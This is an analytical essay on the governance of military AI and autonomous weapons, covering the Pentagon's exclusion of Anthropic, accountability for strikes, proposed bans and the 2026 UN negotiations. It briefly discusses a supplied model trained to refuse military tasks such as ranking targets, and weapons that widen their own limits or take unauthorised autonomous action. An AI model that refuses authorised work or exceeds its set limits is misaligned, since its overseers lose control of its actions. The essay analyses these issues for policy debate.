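| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by 2 votes to 1 |

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. These positions conflicted because American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so lawful purposes include uses that Anthropic had ruled out.

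The two courts considered separate legal designations, so both rulings can stand. In California, the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI, as Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Anthropic argued that the exclusion was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

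The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The majority decided that the department could treat the company as a risk under the 2018 law, a separate question from whether Claude, or any similar model, is reliable enough to run a weapon.

The dispute influenced Congress. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Coons's office linked the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies for insisting on safeguards. The committee's draft also has sections on competition in AI procurement and on including alternative models in the Pentagon's generative AI platform. With more suppliers, the Pentagon would depend less on any one company's terms, and each company's refusal would have less effect.

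### Systems that no company can switch off

Three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the White House issued NSPM-11, a national policy requiring that no company be able to disable or alter an AI system the military depends on. It also orders officials to end certain supplier contracts. That part needs no new law, because the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience if it pays for the work done.

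The demand is reasonable for a weapon in use. If a company could switch off an air defence system during an attack, its executives would have more control over the battle than the commander. An unannounced update is nearly as bad, because test results apply only to the version engineers tested.

The military could meet the demand by keeping a copy of the model on its own computers and installing updates only after testing them. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault could then no longer fix it overnight for every customer, and would have to persuade the armed forces to act. When soldiers died at Dhahran in 1991, a software patch existed but had not reached them. A contract could require the company to report serious faults within a day, and the military to install the correction or record why it had not.

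Controlling its copy of a model doesn't give the military full control over the model. The company that supplies it shapes its behaviour before delivery, and may train it to refuse some requests. The model could then refuse to rank targets in a crowded city without anyone at the company intervening. The military could find such refusals by testing, and could retrain the model if it had the right and the skill. Retraining might also remove a refusal that had protected civilians, so the military should test for that too.

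### Whether suppliers should set limits

Companies know things about their products that buyers don't. An aircraft manufacturer sets limits on speed and weight, and people don't generally consider that undemocratic. A company that has seen its model invent facts is also well placed to say that the model shouldn't identify targets. Anthropic's refusal also led to a public argument about an obscure contract clause, an issue officials might otherwise have settled in private.

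A company's limit based on reliability is different from one based on policy. People whom voters can remove should decide whether the United States uses autonomous weapons that work well. A company's executives answer to its owners, may know little about the military situation, and could impose limits that most citizens would reject. A company that is allowed to refuse to help with autonomous weapons would also be allowed to refuse to supply defences to an ally it dislikes.

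Supplier limits are also an unreliable safeguard, and at best a temporary one, because they depend on the goodwill of the company that sets them. Anthropic had already loosened its own terms for national security work and could do so again under financial pressure. One company's limits don't bind its competitors, so the Pentagon can buy from one that accepts "any lawful use". It may also run models on classified networks where the supplier can't see what users do.

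The claim that elected governments should decide is most persuasive when a legislature has actually decided. In this case, however, the executive wrote the policy, demanded the contract terms and excluded the company. Congress had passed few specific limits on autonomous weapons, and a contract that permits "all lawful uses" protects the public no more than the law does.

A company should probably remain free to decline military work, as long as it does so before the military depends on its product. Once it has delivered a system, it would be better for the company to have a duty to warn than a power to veto. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill moves towards such a duty. Its definition of a reportable incident for AI contractors covers theft of a model, tampering with its training data, and dangerous behaviour that the company had not disclosed, including unauthorised autonomous action.

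American law already gives suppliers some reason to warn the government of dangers in their products. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain lawsuits over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that hid a failed test could lose this protection.

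### Naming a commander

The HALO Act would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. The phrase "class of engagements" is useful for air defence, where one officer could answer for every shot at incoming drones during a watch. But it could also cover a month of strikes across a province, and the designated commander, possibly a general far from the battle, might know very little about any one attack.

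Naming the people responsible for particular decisions would work better, because officers who know beforehand that they will have to answer for a weapon have a reason to ask how well it works. Beyer's bill would require that each commander or operator who authorises, supervises or terminates a use of force be identified. Gillibrand's would require the Pentagon to identify the accountable decision-makers and operators to Congress at least 15 days before it first deploys a high-consequence application or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards.

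A commander can be identified as responsible for a strike without being found criminally liable for it. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in an American air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan. It killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. Klein was known to have requested the strike, but German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they concluded that he had believed only insurgents were there.

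International criminal law also holds commanders responsible for some crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to drones because a drone can't commit a crime. If no subordinate committed one either, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decision to launch the drone was criminal, for instance because the commander knew that it could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

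Criminal trials are therefore likely to be rare, even with clear rules. An armed force can still relieve an officer, withdraw a weapon's approval or refuse to pay a contractor. The right response depends on what went wrong:

| What investigators find | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The operator entered the wrong coordinates | The operator, and perhaps whoever designed a confusing screen |
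| The commander ignored a report of refugees in the area | The commander |
| Officials approved the drone for towns after testing it only in open country | The approving officials |
| The manufacturer concealed a failed test | The manufacturer |
| Everyone acted reasonably, but a rare error occurred | The state, which should compensate the victims and correct the fault |

### The records an investigation needs

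Investigators can tell these cases apart only if someone kept the evidence. They need the orders and limits in force at launch, the software version, the sensor data and the weapon's confidence in its identification. They also need to know who authorised the attack, what that person saw and whether anyone tried to stop it. The HALO Act would require similar records, covering target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review.

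A requirement to record "decision logic" is hard to meet with a neural network. Engineers can record that the network gave an object a 94 percent chance of being a tank, but not a plain-language reason that they can trust. They can instead keep the image and the exact software, then alter the image to see what changes the result. If the network stops labeling a tractor as a tank when they remove the trailer behind it from the image, the trailer probably caused the error.

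If 50 drones each record 20 minutes of video at 4 megabits per second, they produce about 30 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Retrieving the data is harder than storing it, because an attack drone destroys itself and jamming may prevent it from transmitting. Headquarters can at least save the mission settings before launch. The drone can send a few still images whenever it has a link, with priority for the last one before impact.

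The records also have to be hard to falsify. Software can add to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who altered an entry would have to recalculate every code from that point on, and an independent office that held copies of the codes would notice. The unit that carried out a strike should not be able to delete its own records. An inspector could test the system by picking ten ordinary strikes at random and trying to reconstruct who decided what.

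### Whether anyone is fairly to blame

Good records might show that nobody deserves much blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that this makes it unethical to use highly autonomous weapons in war. A just war, in his view, requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each wrongful death. If a machine learns and makes its own choices, its programmers can't fairly be blamed for choices they could not have foreseen, especially if they warned users of the risk. The commander can't fairly be blamed either, because the commander did not make those choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer.

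The argument doesn't apply well to a Harpy, which attacks signals in a library that people chose. It is more plausible for a weapon that learns during a mission or a strike that a team of AI agents planned. Even then, a commander who sends a weapon to a busy road, knowing that it wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 200, has chosen to impose that risk. The commander can be to blame without having foreseen which vehicle the weapon would hit.

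An autonomous weapon can kill a family even when the risk was small and the decision to use it was reasonable. The same can happen when a conventional bomb's guidance fails, so this isn't a special objection to autonomy. But autonomy can spread the decision among more people. For example, an engineer accepts a slightly worse sensor, a tester skips tests in fog, an official approves the weapon for one more region, and a commander extends the mission by an hour. Each decision is defensible, but together they may make a wrongful attack likely. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

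Holding one commander responsible for everything an automated weapon does would be simple but often unfair. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not write the computer's broad criteria or choose their own training, and they were not to blame for the late arrival of their communications equipment. If officers expect punishment for faults they can't detect, some will avoid useful weapons and others will hide mistakes. It is fairer to hold commanders accountable when they had reliable information about the weapon and could refuse to use it. Senior officials who withheld that information or the power to refuse share the responsibility.

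A state can accept responsibility even when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the cruiser Vincennes shot down their airliner in 1988. Such payments help the victims' relatives, but unless the government also publishes what went wrong, the next crew may get the same training and use the same display.

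## Whether autonomy can be kept out of armed forces altogether

Investigations and payments come only after a weapon has killed the wrong people. Many governments and campaigners would rather keep autonomous weapons out of armed forces. Some would exclude all of them, some only certain types, and some only particular software functions.

### A ban on all autonomous weapons

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global ban on autonomous weapons, describing them as "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). If only a person should decide to kill, the moral objection to these weapons remains even if better sensors reduce their mistakes.

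A total ban also has practical advantages. States would not have to agree on a list of permitted targets, and permitted uses could not gradually expand, as they did when the Pentagon stopped requiring people to be on site with exempt defensive weapons.

Keeping autonomy out of armed forces altogether is difficult mainly because dozens of them already rely on autonomous weapons for defence. UN talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the description depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on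 a system's purpose or main function.

A ship's gun that can fire at missiles by itself would probably count as autonomous, and so would a Patriot battery with an automatic mode. Under a total ban, their owners would have to remove the automatic mode. States could exempt defensive weapons instead, but then they would have to define defence, which is hard because even a gun on a robot deep in enemy territory defends the robot.

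Guterres now campaigns for a narrower ban. In August 2026 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft wording for such a treaty. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with target profiles that represent people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

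The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, but may look much the same to a sensor as one who is still fighting. The ICRC also fears that armed groups or criminals would get hold of these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

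This ban would allow most defensive systems now in service. Ships' guns and Patriots could keep their automatic modes, subject to the ICRC's other limits, because the missiles and military aircraft they shoot at are military by nature. A sentry gun that recognises intruders would have to lose any mode in which it fires without an operator's approval.

The line between people and objects is unclear, since a tank usually has people inside who may also want to surrender. The ban would mainly protect people on foot. Armies would also give up a lot by accepting it. Pilots in Ukraine use drones to hunt individual soldiers every day, and an army short of pilots has an obvious reason to automate the job. That makes the ban more valuable but harder to negotiate.

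Some campaigners distrust partial treaties. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* questions whether states should risk an instrument that covers only some autonomous weapons and leaves the others unregulated. It argues that states refused to do this with anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The group was objecting to limiting the talks to "lethal" weapons, and its objection applies less to the ICRC's plan, which sets rules for the weapons it does not ban. Landmines are also an odd example, because the 1997 treaty is itself partial, banning mines that people set off but leaving anti-vehicle mines to older, looser rules.

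### A ban on particular functions

States could also allow autonomous weapons but forbid certain software behaviors, such as widening the weapon's own limits, choosing new targets after losing contact, or learning during a mission. The HALO Act would restrict the first two.

A ban on functions can apply to a drone, a warship and a targeting program alike, so an army could not avoid it by moving the software to another machine. Defensive systems already in service would need few changes, because a ship's gun doesn't need to redraw its own firing zone. The idea has some support at the UN. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the subjects that experts still had to discuss, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

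However, a ban on specific functions may permit what supporters of a total ban most want to prevent. A drone could stay within its assigned area and two-hour limit while attacking everyone there who carried something shaped like a rifle.

The table compares what would happen to four weapons.

| Weapon | Total ban | ICRC's proposal | Ban on a weapon widening its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires at missiles by itself | Loses its automatic mode, unless states exempt it | Allowed within limits | Allowed |
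| A Harpy that searches for enemy radars | Banned | Allowed within limits and away from civilians | Allowed |
| A drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself | Banned | Banned | Allowed if it keeps to its limits |
| A drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot chose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row depends on the difference between a chosen target and a class of targets. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system picks objects within it, the system still fits the description of an autonomous weapon. This definition is clearer than the Pentagon's similar phrase, but it doesn't settle what a swarm may do once a formation has scattered.

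### What armed forces would lose

Missile defence is the best argument against a total ban on autonomy. Suppose a missile appears over a ship's horizon 25 km away and flies at 700 metres a second. It will hit in about 36 seconds, and a gun with a range of 2 km has less than three seconds to shoot at it. An officer could approve the shot at a single missile as it approached, but if eight arrived together and each approval took 10 seconds, the officer would need 80 seconds. The crew therefore has to approve the whole defence in advance by switching on the automatic mode.

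This argument supports an exception for weapons that fire at incoming missiles, but not for drones that hunt for trucks, because nobody has to destroy a truck within 36 seconds. The exception still carries some risk, because a computer has to tell missiles from aircraft, and the Patriot's computer got that wrong in 2003.

Jamming is a reason for autonomy in attack as well as defence, because it can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. But a total ban would still allow drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, as well as final guidance to a target that a pilot has chosen. The ban would weaken an army most at long range, against moving targets that nobody can see before the link fails.

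A government may also fear that its rivals would cheat or never join. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". This worry is greatest for missile defence, since a fleet without automatic guns could lose its ships to an enemy that had not signed the treaty. It is weaker for weapons that target people, because an army that gave those up would still have artillery, guided missiles and remotely piloted drones, and would avoid some attacks on its own troops and on civilians.

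Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. They could, because an accurate drone may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. But a drone with a human pilot can be just as accurate, so much of the benefit may come from precision rather than autonomy.

### What governments say they want

Russia told the September meeting that international law already fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It calls human control important but wants each state to choose what form it takes.

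The United States praised the expert group's work on human judgment and asked for several more years of talks, with more meetings each year and perhaps subgroups for legal and technical questions. The talks would clarify how existing law applies and what measures could help states follow it. At the November conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

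China said little in September. It supported developing rules under the CCW and a next step that everyone could accept, but did not explicitly support a binding treaty. In a 2022 working paper, it had proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve beyond what people expect. If the ban covers only weapons with all five, China could support it and give up almost nothing, because few armies would want such weapons.

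Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand want to negotiate a treaty now. Austria said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject "will not solve any outstanding issues". New Zealand argued that a binding treaty would set common standards and last longer than a voluntary agreement. Like the ICRC, New Zealand wants some weapons prohibited and the rest regulated.

Like the United States and Russia, Turkey and India are sceptical. Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. India asked states not to stigmatise new technology and preferred further deliberation. Even if the United States and Russia changed their minds, consensus would still require Turkey and India to agree.

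### The text that experts agreed in September

The expert group had a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report, which is not binding, describes autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them and calls for control and human judgment.

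谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised a Washington Post investigation for Xinhua, China's state news agency. It reported that American and Russian diplomats weakened the text in a closed session on the last day. They pushed through the removal of requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

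The Post noted that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several that diplomats removed. The United States therefore opposed international commitments to some of the rules it sets for its own forces, possibly because the Pentagon was revising the directive at the time and wanted to remain free to change it.

The ICRC's main proposals had already failed by July. Earlier drafts allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, but that limit was gone by July, and the July draft contained no ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC still thought the July text was strong enough to start treaty negotiations. After the September cuts, Brazil complained that the report had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, but still called it a firm foundation.

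### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and many treaty supporters saw the one in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 as their best chance of getting one. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru made the main proposal, suggesting 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft by the end of 2027.

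Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday. A clear majority then backed negotiating a binding protocol, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports how the wording changed as the other governments made concessions.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
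| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

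Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, concluded that states would have to pursue one elsewhere.

Thöni has a point, because the old mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the new mandate does not commit governments to prohibiting anything, and those that removed safeguards in September can do so again. The most likely result by 2028 seems to be a voluntary text that mostly restates existing law, unless Russia or the United States changes its position.

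Counts of support for a treaty may also be too high. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Some of them might accept a treaty only if the major military powers joined.

### The General Assembly and the military AI summits

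Support for rules looks much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 2023, 164 states backed a resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons, the ICRC reported. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained. By 2025 the United States was voting against the annual resolution too. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution in an Assembly committee.

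Resolutions like these aren't binding, but a majority of the Assembly can start treaty negotiations. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. States with autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty on them. Russia told the September meeting that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants treaty negotiations, also warned that leaving the CCW for separate talks could deepen divisions.

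Panama was interested in another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a special conference on a new protocol. However, members would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as they did the original convention. Russia might therefore be able to block the protocol even if a majority called the conference without its agreement.

Governments have also met at three summits on responsible military AI, which produced voluntary principles. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first statement in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the third, and the United States and China both declined. The summits may still help officials learn from each other, but support for even voluntary principles has weakened.

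### Why a ban is hard to verify

An inspector can count tanks or missile silos, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that needs a pilot. The two may have the same camera, motor, processor and warhead, and differ only in their software.

Suppose a country owns 1,000 piloted drones and has a program, not yet installed, that would let them choose targets. Ten technicians who each need 10 minutes per drone could install it on all 1,000 in about 17 hours. The country could comply with a ban for years, break it within a day, and reinstall the old software after the war.

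The UN group's description also complicates a ban because it depends on what a system is capable of. If a drone counts as capable only when the program is installed, a government can keep the program ready on a disk. Including drones that could easily have the program installed would classify almost every armed drone with a camera and a modern processor as autonomous. A treaty would need a rule about stored software and testing as well as weapons in the field.

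Governments also have good reason to keep their software secret, because source code could show an enemy how to fool a weapon's sensors. Turkey told the expert group that the group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data.

Verification is somewhat easier for large weapons. A country has to test a missile defence system or an uncrewed warship many times, often where satellites can watch, and a navy has few enough ships for inspectors to check. Small drones are much harder to monitor because companies build millions of them, many from civilian parts.

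### Possible ways to check compliance

Logs could show whether a person had approved each attack. If 50 drones in a stock of 1,000 had been used against the rules, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have nearly a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of them. But the owner could keep those 50 in another warehouse. Linked codes can reveal that somebody altered a record, but not that a drone made a flight it never recorded. Logs also contain military secrets, so a rival government is unlikely to see them during a war. They are more useful to a country's own investigators, or to allies that share weapons.

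Hardware could require a human command for each attack. A small circuit between the computer and the warhead would block the signal to detonate until it received a code from the operator's console, and each code would work for only one attack. An update to the targeting software could not remove the circuit. Inspectors could examine it without reading that software, and a simple circuit is much easier to check than a neural network.

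The circuit would accept the code no matter who or what sent it, so an army could connect the console to a program that approved every target within a second. Technicians could also bypass the circuit. A drone that needed a code just before impact would be useless whenever the enemy jammed its link. The operator could send the code before the link failed, but the drone might still be far from any target at that point. This kind of hardware would prevent accidents and casual rule-breaking better than deliberate cheating by a government.

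States could more easily agree to declare which of their weapons have autonomous modes, what those weapons may attack and who approves their use. In September, the United States suggested voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law of war to these weapons, and India suggested discussing how states put the agreed elements into practice. A false declaration might go unnoticed for years, but it would give whistleblowers, journalists and foreign intelligence services a specific claim to disprove. In wartime, an enemy can also examine wreckage, which is how Ukraine learned much of what it knows about Russia's V2U drone.

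Governments could also tell each other about malfunctions, perhaps through channels like the US-Chinese one for AI incidents. That might prevent retaliation for an accident, but it would do little to expose cheating, because a government that had secretly deployed a banned weapon would be very unlikely to report its malfunctions.

These measures could make violations riskier and help willing governments show that they comply, but they could not assure a government that a rival's drones would still need pilots on the first day of a war. A treaty is therefore more likely to last if its members would be reasonably safe even when somebody cheated. This again favours banning weapons that target people over banning missile defences.

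### Landmines and blinding lasers

Earlier bans have worked without strong verification. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. The protocol does not provide for inspections, yet no army is known to have adopted such lasers as a regular weapon.

The ban on blinding lasers was easy to accept because few armies had invested in these weapons, soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy, and deliberately blinding people disgusted the public. The ban's narrow scope also helped. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, even though some of these can damage eyes.

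A ban on autonomous weapons would have few of these advantages. Armies already use them, and jamming makes them more valuable every year. The UN group has also rejected a definition based on purpose, the kind that helped keep the laser ban narrow. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes closest to the laser precedent, since few armies openly rely on these weapons and many people find them repugnant. But they would probably be far more useful in battle than blinding lasers were.

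Campaigners and supportive governments got a ban on anti-personnel mines by working outside the CCW. After the CCW produced only partial limits in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they finished in 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined and destroyed over 55 million mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. The United States never joined, but it hardly used such mines in the next two decades, so the ban may also have influenced governments outside it.

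The mine ban is good evidence that a treaty can help even if the major powers don't join. But mines were easier to police than software, because they stay in the ground for years and deminers can find them and often identify the maker. They were also easier to give up, because armies had come to see them as less useful in modern war.

That judgment changed after Russia invaded Ukraine, where both sides have laid huge minefields. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. They had to give six months' notice. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, so it also had to buy or build new ones. A country leaving a ban on autonomous weapons might only have to update its drones.
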